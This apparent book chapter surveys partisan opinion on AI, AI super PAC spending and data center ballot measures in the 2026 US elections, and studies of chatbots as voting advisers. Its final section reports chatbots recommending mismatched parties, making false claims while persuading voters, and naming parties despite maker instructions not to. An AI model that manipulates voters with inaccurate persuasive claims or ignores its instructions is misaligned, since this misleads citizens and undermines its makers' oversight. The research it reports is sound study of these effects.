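Jones pays for the survey himself, so the daily sample is small. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones converted their answers to a scale from −3 to +3.

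Support averaged 0.99 over the first 30 daily estimates and 0.46 over the last 30. Jones estimates that support rose by about 0.4 points a year until April 2025 and then fell by about 1 point a year. The average respondent still slightly favored further development at the end.

The parties also changed places. Since December 2024, Republicans have on average supported AI development more than Democrats. Jones offers three possible reasons:

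- Republicans may like AI more as it becomes a bigger business.
- Democrats may like it less because of its association with Elon Musk.
- People may see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party is in government.

The third reason fits the date best, since Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The AI business grew too gradually to explain a change in a single month, and dislike of Musk would explain why Democrats cooled but not why Republicans warmed. Trump's policies as president may have added to the change, but they can't have started it, because he did not take office until January 2025.

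But the date may be less meaningful than it looks. Eleven respondents a day make about 330 a month, with fewer than half from each party, so the monthly averages are rough. The respondents are also paid volunteers from an online pool. A larger and more representative series shows that Democrats were growing more worried about AI well before the 2024 election. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell 9 points after 2023, to 50%. Much of the Democrats' change came while Joe Biden was president, so being out of power can't have caused all of it.

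The near-equal figures from June 2025 could mean that the parties had come to agree, or that support was rising in one party and falling in the other and happened to be about equal that year. Jones's data favor the second reading. The next few years should help separate the explanations, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and Jones plans to keep collecting answers until at least June. If support depends on which party is in power, the gap should shrink.

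### What divided state legislators

Politicians had to take positions on AI before most voters did. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how state legislators did this between 2019 and 2022, when neither party had a settled position. They surveyed legislators and followed several AI bills from the first hearing to the final vote.

| Bill | Main requirement | Result |
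|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that scores defendants' risk before trial | Let the public inspect how the software works | Passed unanimously |
| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of job interviews | Tell applicants and get their consent | Passed with support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, change to the same law | Report the race of applicants and hires | Passed, with a small group of Republicans against |
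| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Insurers test their own systems for discrimination | Passed on a party-line vote |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Pause new purchases by police and schools | Passed with support from both parties |

The Idaho bill shows how a sponsor can avoid a party fight. It first required the software to be free of racial bias. Opponents denied the bias existed or called it theoretical, so the bill's Republican sponsor began to stress that nobody could see inside the "black box". The final version dropped the bias requirement and kept the one about openness. In Illinois, the 2019 law required only notice and consent. Some Republicans left the coalition when the 2021 amendment added race and a reporting requirement for companies.

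Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI divides the parties when a bill connects it to something they already fight about, such as racial justice or the size of government. Who speaks for the bill also matters. In the Colorado insurance debate, civil rights and consumer groups faced the insurance industry, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and some of the previous year's opponents voted for it. The academics appear to have provided an expert cue, but the two bills differed in too many other ways to attribute the change to them alone. For example, discrimination was the main subject of the first debate but only one of several in the second.

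The survey found a similar pattern. Overall, 65% of the legislators favored starting to regulate AI now, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. But the parties divided over how to act, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and they also gave much more weight than Democrats to private companies' views.

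Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators the researchers contacted replied, and many of those who did probably already cared about AI. The researchers also looked only at bills that became law, so they may have missed the worst party fights. Still, legislators shared a worry about AI and disagreed about the remedy several years before national polls showed the same pattern.

### Shared worry and divided trust

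In the fall of 2026, about eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fortune reports that most Democrats and most Republicans held both views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

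Polls differ on whether Democrats and Republicans are equally worried about how fast AI is advancing. At the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Republicans may have changed their minds during the campaign, while Trump was citing China as a reason not to slow down. But the two polls used different samples and wording, so they are not enough to establish a trend.

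Party differences are clearer when pollsters ask people whom they trust. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. Democrats thus trusted the EU more than their own government, which Trump had led for two months. CBS News similarly found that Democrats doubted that government policy would ensure the proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

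Competition with China is the other source of division. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Voters were less divided in a July 2024 poll cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), in which 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible. That question described caution as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made the careful approach easy to choose, so the two polls are only loosely comparable.

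Voters may favor caution on AI even when they worry about falling behind other countries. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters wanted to develop AI carefully and two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters would accept stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead. But Balara found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

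These results can all be true. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both think that AI could escape human control and want the government to prevent it. The Republican trusts Trump's officials to run the tests, worries that strict limits would let China take the lead, and wants one national rule. The Democrat thinks those officials are too close to the companies and wants California to act as long as Washington does not. They would agree on a poll question about human control but disagree on one about state laws.

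The economic side of AI may divide people in a similar way. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how they expected AI to affect jobs, prices and product quality. Those who saw AI as a threat wanted policies that would delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs were already correlated with party preferences, and the researchers warn that politicians could exploit them. Because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether people took their beliefs from their parties.

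### Voters without a party to follow

For now, many Americans see neither party as worth following on AI. In July 2026, 51% said they agreed with neither party on AI policy (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). In an NBC News poll reported in March (The Washington Times, 2026), 33% of voters said both parties were inadequate on the issue, and another 24% saw little difference between them.

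Views on AI divide more clearly by party when a question pushes people to choose a side. In April 2026, Fox News asked voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% named the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight but still large, and it probably reflects opinions of Harris and Trump more than knowledge of AI. People can use party loyalty as a shortcut on AI, though half the public does not yet feel the need to.

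### Should AI safety stay out of party politics?

Jones warns that AI may divide the parties as climate science has. This worry follows from Zaller's model, in which attentive voters move apart once their leaders disagree. If Democrats became the party that warns about superintelligence, many Republicans might reject the warning because it came from Democrats, even though scientists had given it first. A party divide would also make it harder to keep a prohibition in place until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. The prohibition would have to survive many changes of government, and a law that only one party supports may last only as long as that party's majority. Jacobson and colleagues think that cooperation between the parties will erode unless people work to preserve it.

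However, voters can only choose between parties that differ. Someone who wants stricter rules on AI gets no help from a party label if both parties make the same vague promises. Downs's account of party cues depends on a track record, which parties build by taking and defending positions. Competition also gives politicians a reason to act. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg survey, sees "real potential rewards to either party" if it can convince the public that it has the right approach.

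Whether party cues help voters judge AI depends largely on what the parties compete over. If both accept that AI could escape human control and argue about which of them would better prevent it, their supporters can follow the party cue and still have an accurate view of the danger. If one party says the danger is real and the other calls it a hoax, supporters will use party loyalty to settle a factual question it can't answer. The polls suggest that the parties could still compete in the first way, since most people in both want human control. The race with China is most likely to lead to the second, because voters who believe their country must win have a motive to believe that winning is safe.

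Campaigners also cannot keep the issue out of politics, because Trump and members of both parties have already taken positions on it. They can choose who speaks for them and how they describe the problem, as the Idaho sponsor did. But agreement between the parties can require a weaker law. Mary Flowers, a Democrat in the Illinois legislature, argued that merely notifying job applicants might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. The Idaho bill won its unanimous vote only after its sponsor dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias.

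## AI money and data center votes in the 2026 US elections

In 1988, a California driver could find out which ballot measures insurers were funding and vote against them. The 2026 elections gave Americans a chance to respond to AI companies in the same way. Investors and executives from the industry spent heavily on races for Congress, and on November 3 some towns and counties voted on data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services.

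### Two networks of AI money

Much of the AI money in congressional races came through two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that one network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and one national standard for AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, summarizes its argument that AI will bring abundance, while regulation protects established companies and helps China.

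Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Public First's leaders think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the leading laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the group $1 million, and Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit.

Donors on both sides could sincerely believe in the policies they support, but they could also profit from them. Light rules would save AI companies money, while strict rules might cost Anthropic less than competitors that have done less work on safety.

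Estimates of the groups' spending differ. Gage counts $72.3 million by November 6. Public First and other groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million of that, more than the $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation. Sataua reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) that another tracker's total was $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Viewers of the networks' advertisements could easily have missed the connection to AI. An advertisement has to name the group that paid for it, but both networks advertised through separate groups for each party. Leading the Future used Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, while Public First used Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. A voter would have to look up these names to learn where the money came from.

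### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that regulates AI. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

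Suppose a Democrat in the district wanted stricter rules for AI and knew only that Leading the Future opposed Bores. All the candidates were Democrats, so she had no party cue, but she could reason like a driver in 1988. AI investors were paying to defeat Bores, so they probably expected his laws to cost them money, and he was probably the candidate she wanted.

She might then have read *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), which reported a week before the vote that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. If she had planned to vote against whichever candidate the AI industry wanted, she could no longer tell which candidate that was.

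She could still use the spending as a cue if she learned what each network wanted. But she would also have to decide whether Anthropic supported strict rules because it feared AI or because it expected to gain from them, much as she would with Altman's warnings. Anthropic's role in the election was also hard to establish. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company did not allow the nonprofit to spend Anthropic's money on elections. The two networks also did not correspond exactly to two companies, since employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI had given money to a group allied with Public First.

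The attack on Bores could also have misled her about Lasher. She might have assumed that Leading the Future preferred Lasher because he would go easy on the industry, but he was also campaigning on AI safety. The network may have cared less about which of them won than about making an example of Bores, who warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other politicians from regulating AI. If that was its purpose, she could have learned little about the other candidates from the spending.

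Bores lost even though the network that supported him spent nearly twice as much as the one that opposed him, so his defeat doesn't show that AI money works. Nor does it show that voters rejected his views on AI, because they had plenty of other cues, which Nichols (2026) described shortly before the vote in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both endorsed him. President Kennedy's grandson and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking Trump, were also running. A voter who had trusted Nadler for years could follow his endorsement without thinking about AI.

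### South Carolina and the November results

The AI groups were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If a candidate loses votes when people learn who is funding her campaign, her backers should stay out of close races or be hard to notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge also found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

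South Carolina's Senate race was the closest parallel to 1988. Darline Graham, a Republican, had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's seat only in July, so voters had little record to judge her by. American Mission and a group that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name.

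*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an advertisement that told voters what to infer from Graham's funding. Its narrator said that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign" to escape regulation and that she would "put their needs ahead of yours". In 1988 drivers had to make the same kind of inference about the insurers themselves. However, the group behind the advertisement keeps its donors secret, so viewers could not find out who had paid for it.

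Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7% in a strongly Republican state. Candidates elsewhere used the same kind of attack. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep campaigning against the industry. One of these advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, because an AI super PAC supported her. Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group whose donors include teachers' unions and AI industry employees, said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic". All five candidates it opposed in the general election lost.

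Democrats won almost everywhere that November, which may partly explain why these results seem to show voters using the industry's money as a cue. The results also fit Robison's finding that donations from interested groups make people less willing to follow their own party. The table covers only the general-election races that Gage names, so it leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future spent much of its money.

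| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

The candidates' results depended almost entirely on party rather than on which network supported them, which suggests that AI money did not decide these races. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won even though Public First spent more than three times as much on his Republican opponent. The Democratic wave cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but many things could have decided a single race.

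A group's record also depends on which races it enters. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network whose spokesman pointed to winners in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The choice of races may also partly explain Guardrails Alliance's perfect record, because most of its targets were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans.

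How much AI seemed to matter to voters depended on what pollsters asked. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll that asked voters to name, in their own words, the most important issue for their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both results can be true, because a voter whose most important issue is the cost of living may also count data centers as a major factor because of her electricity bill. Neither poll measured whether anyone would have voted differently without the issue.

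After the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. That seems about right for the congressional results, though a smaller effect in South Carolina is plausible.

The campaigns also told voters more about prices and corruption than about the dangers of AI. Tech Oversight found that the most common advertisements linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to paid influence in Washington. One exception was a Montana advertisement in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

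### Forty-one votes on data centers

The local measures let people vote on the industry more directly. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 of them on November 3, about half in Ohio. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Developers' only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain large projects.

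Some measures were outright bans, and others set conditions:

- Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would exceed one of three limits: 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power, or half a million gallons of water daily.
- Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives.
- Ashville, Ohio, held a referendum on the terms that would guide the village's negotiations with EdgeConneX, a data center company. Voters rejected them.

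Residents of Edgewater, Florida, voted overwhelmingly to put a ban in the city's charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Nine of the 41 measures were advisory.

Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) groups the measures by what a yes vote would do, so readers can tell opposition to data centers from a habit of voting no. In Ashville a no vote went against the developer, but in Grove City and Perry residents had to vote yes to restrict development. Across the country, voters approved 27 of the 28 restrictive measures and none of the 13 favorable ones, so most of them probably understood what their vote would do. Confused voters often choose "no" because it feels safe, as the Los Angeles Times pollster expected them to in 1988, but that can't explain these results.

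Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters opposed development overall and that more than half the measures began as citizen initiatives. Residents who gather signatures for a ban usually live where many of their neighbors already want one, and a town that welcomes a data center may never hold a vote. The 40-to-1 tally therefore exaggerates how uniform national opinion is. Still, Rouhandeh cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centers in their area.

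An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney also describes worries about air pollution and water, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. Grove City's limits on acres, megawatts and gallons closely match these concerns, which don't depend on what the computers would be used for.

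### How the measures compare with 1988

| | California insurance measures, 1988 | Data center measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies wanted | Announced for some measures, hidden for others | Plain wherever a company had asked to build |
| What voters had to compare | Five competing measures | Usually one proposal or rule |
| What voters stood to lose | Money, through higher premiums | Money, through higher electricity bills, and also land and water |
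| Where the parties stood | Neither was closely identified with a measure | Republicans in Congress were friendlier to data centers than Democrats |
| How voters divided | The winning measure got 51% | 77% opposed development |

In most respects, a data center was the easier case for voters. A driver voting in 1988 had to work out which of five propositions to connect with the insurers, and the insurers' spending helped her do it. A resident of Ashville had only one question to consider, and she didn't need to follow campaign spending because EdgeConneX was negotiating with her village.

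Party cues were stronger than in 1988 but still mixed. Rouhandeh reports that Newsweek rated members of Congress on data centers from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and that Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. But Hashim and colleagues note that a super PAC supported by Trump was attacking Democrats for their own links to data centers, so voters in either party could hear the other party blamed for them.

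It is harder to tell whether the developer's gain is the resident's loss. Higher premiums moved money from drivers to insurers, but a data center can raise a neighbor's electricity bill and also pay taxes to her town. Suppose a town bans a data center to keep bills down, and the developer builds it ten miles away on the same electricity network. Bills in the first town may rise anyway, and the second town collects the taxes. A resident who cared only about her bill might have voted differently had she known this, in which case her vote fails the informed-vote test. A resident who wanted to protect farmland or a local water supply still got what she voted for.

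Vote totals can't show how residents decided. They may have used the developer's position as a reason to vote the other way, as the drivers did. Or they may have known the plan well enough not to need a shortcut, since it concerned land they drove past every day. Others may just have wanted to vote against technology companies. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask residents what they wanted, what the measure would do and where the developer stood, then compare the votes of people who knew different things. That comparison would still have the same problem as Lupia's, because people choose what to learn, and those who choose differently may also differ in other ways that affect their votes.

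The votes are even weaker evidence of how people judge the risks of advanced AI. A resident who uses a chatbot every day and hopes for superintelligence can vote against a nearby data center because of the noise. Another who fears extinction can vote for it to gain the tax revenue, because she expects the company to train the same system elsewhere if her town refuses. A developer's wish to build is useful evidence about who will bear the local burdens, but not about whether anyone could control the AI.

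The votes could still slow AI. Hashim reports that after the election Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. If that happens, people who were mostly thinking about their electricity bills will have helped delay advanced AI, and campaigners on both sides will be tempted to treat their votes as a judgment on AI.

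## Chatbots as voting advisers

A voter who can't work out who paid for an advertisement can ask a chatbot, and she can also ask it how to vote. This takes even less effort than the other shortcuts, because she only has to say what she wants and doesn't need to know where any party, company or expert stands.

Most people don't yet ask chatbots for voting advice. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, surveyed more than 1,000 Dutch citizens around the time of the October 2025 national election. About one in ten said they were likely to ask AI for election advice, and 77% said they were unlikely to. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask, compared with 5.9% of those 55 and older. In Britain, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute estimated that 13%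 of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

As voting advisers, chatbots are still much less well known in the Netherlands than online voting guides. Voters using a guide say whether they agree with a list of statements, and the guide compares their answers with the parties' positions. In a survey of 4,948 eligible voters, 63% had come across such a guide during the 2025 campaign (van de Koppel, 2026, *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025*). But guides mostly attract people who are young, educated and already interested in politics (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*). Chatbots come built into apps that people open for other reasons, so they could reach voters who would never look for a guide.

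### The Dutch test

Eight days before the Dutch election, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice after testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes how it used statements from two established voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to write profiles of imaginary voters who each agreed with a particular party. It then asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile and checked whether the advice fitted the party the profile was based on.

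The chatbots often did not recommend the party that matched a voter's profile. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that in more than 56% of cases their first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and the alliance's at 25%. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party BBB first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

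Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that the authority used 200 profiles for each party in parliament. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so for any two parties, a perfect adviser would have put one or the other first about 13% of the time. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500 profiles, but the 13% holds as long as every party had the same number.

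The authority calls this a vacuum cleaner effect, in which one party on each side draws in the voters around it. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggested that a chatbot predicts a likely answer, and a well-known party on the voter's side of the political spectrum is a safe guess. This explanation fits the two parties the chatbots recommended most, which were also forecast to win the most seats. It fits less well with JA21, a young right-wing party that the chatbots recommended surprisingly often despite its limited press coverage.

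The test favored the guides over the chatbots. The authority built its profiles from the guides' own statements and used the guides to determine the correct answers, so the test could not reveal mistakes in them. It also used profiles that matched one party exactly, though few real voters agree with one party on everything. But such profiles should be the easiest to place, so the chatbots' failures on them are hard to excuse.

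We can't tell whether the advice changed any votes. The chatbots seldom put the centrist party D66 first, yet its leader, Rob Jetten, claimed victory, according to a report International IDEA cites from two days after the election.

Chatbots also caused problems in the municipal elections of March 2026, when small websites offered voting aids built on them. Local media reported that one aid recommended parties that were not running. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026), a record of questions in the Dutch parliament, the interior minister said that the creator of one such site had taken it offline and that no Dutch body had the power to act against the others.

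### Advice for 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza tested chatbot advice using real voters' opinions. In a survey taken after Germany's 2025 election, voters gave their positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and rated how important each issue was to them. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash these answers, but not the voters' age or education, and told it to recommend a party to each person based on the answers. The files they uploaded seem to have also listed each person's actual vote, which could have influenced some recommendations.

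They scored the match between a voter and a party with the kind of formula that voting guides use:

match = −(importance × distance between voter and party), added up over the issues

Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. Suppose a voter is at 8 on immigration, which she rates 5 for importance, and at 4 on taxes, which she rates 2. A party at 6 on immigration and 4 on taxes scores −(5 × 2 + 2 × 0) = −10. A party at 9 on both scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 5) = −15. The first party suits her better, although the second is closer to her on immigration, the issue she cares about more. The researchers took the parties' positions from a survey of experts.

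By this measure, Gemini recommended a better match than the party the person had voted for in just over half of cases. In about a third it named the same party, and in 12% it named a worse one. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. In Lau and Redlawsk's mock elections, by contrast, shortcuts helped sophisticated voters and seemed to hurt the others. A chatbot connects voters' opinions to parties for them, which is the part that novices find hard.

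But these people did not necessarily vote badly. A voter may agree with a party on three issues and still reject it because of its leader, its record or its other policies. The score also doesn't measure whether voters would keep their opinions if they knew more, so a better match meets only part of the informed-vote standard.

Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD too often, to 29% of the sample, compared with 19% under the formula and 15% who said they had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke too rarely, to under 2%, compared with 5% under the formula. As in the Netherlands, most mistakes were a wrong party on the correct side of politics.

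Atkinson and Saproza could not establish the reason. The AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or Gemini may place the parties differently than the experts do. A simple calculator would have followed the formula every time, and anyone could have inspected it.

Errors like these don't cancel out when many people use the same few systems. If a tenth of German voters followed Gemini instead of the formula, the AfD would gain about one percentage point. A much smaller shift could have mattered in 2025, when the BSW, another party that Gemini hardly ever recommended, won 4.98% of the vote and missed the 5% it needed to enter parliament.

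### Chatbots that argue

A chatbot can also defend its recommendation and answer objections. In *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The successful methods worked largely by getting the model to give more information. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the more persuasive methods made the models less accurate.

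That month in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues described experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were false. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims.

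These results show why it is risky for voters to rely on a detailed answer, even though they may reasonably take the detail as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Under Lupia and McCubbins's conditions, a speaker also needs a reason to be honest, and a model trained to persuade has been rewarded for persuading people rather than for honesty.

Campaigns may find it hard to get such results outside an experiment, because voters can refuse to talk. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. People found contact from an AI chatbot less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner, and thought worse of the organization behind it. Such reluctance protects voters less when they start the conversation themselves.

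Chatbots can also teach people about politics when they aren't being used to persuade. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that talking with a chatbot improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Feeling informed is weaker evidence of learning, since a persuasive falsehood can also make people feel informed.

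### When people hear that the chatbot is biased

Voters may judge a chatbot by its apparent politics, as they judge other advisers. President Trump has issued an order against AI he calls "woke," while some activists on the left have urged people to quit ChatGPT over OpenAI executives' political donations. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how such attacks affect a chatbot's influence. Robison also ran the experiments on parties and lobbyists' money.

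The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Each person discussed the view for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had been told to argue for the economists' position and stay truthful. Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the other party. A second group read a stronger version that included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Trump for Democrats or with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. A third group read only that AI has biases which companies try to correct, and a fourth read nothing.

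Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who read the stronger warning. The shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% after the stronger warning.

Both party warnings had a significantly larger effect than the general one, so people were reacting to which party the chatbot seemed to favor and not just to the idea that AI makes mistakes. A party warning is a party cue about the adviser rather than the policy. The party warnings worked on both Democrats and Republicans, with no clear difference between them.

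Warned participants kept listening to the chatbot, and those who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison read this as motivated reasoning, though a sensible person would also question an adviser more closely after hearing that it was biased against her. The warning was not noticeably more effective among strong partisans or people who distrusted the other party, though we might expect it to be if loyalty were the whole explanation.

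The chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect despite the warning, and whether that is encouraging or worrying depends on whether the chatbot is right. The warning made people more resistant to a chatbot that was telling them what economists believe. It would presumably also help them resist a dishonest chatbot, but it gave them no way to tell whether a chatbot was honest.

A chatbot that openly identifies with a party can have little effect on people's policy opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American partisans discussed an issue with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agored or disagreed with them. People felt warmer toward the other party after its chatbot agreed with them, but their own positions did not detectably change in any condition, even when a chatbot from their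 own party disagreed. Nearly all the other effects were gone a month later. The participants had chosen issues that mattered to them, and party cues usually have less influence on such issues.

### Asking a chatbot about AI policy

A chatbot's maker rarely has much at stake in a question about rent control. But a voter who asks ChatGPT whether to support Sanders's ban on superintelligence is consulting a product of a company the ban would restrict. Switching to Anthropic's Claude would not remove the conflict of interest, because Anthropic has also put money into the fight over AI rules, and she could find a business reason for whatever answer either chatbot gives.

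This matters even if a chatbot has no interests of its own, because its maker chooses how to train and instruct it. Training and instructions were the two methods that most increased persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. However, makers don't fully control what their chatbots say. OpenAI said before the 2024 US election that it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the chatbots they tried would usually name a party when pressed.

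Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between human rivals. The four chatbots in the Dutch test came from competing companies, yet the authority found the same kind of distortion across them. Companies train chatbots on much of the same text, so chatbots can share a mistake that benefits none of the companies.

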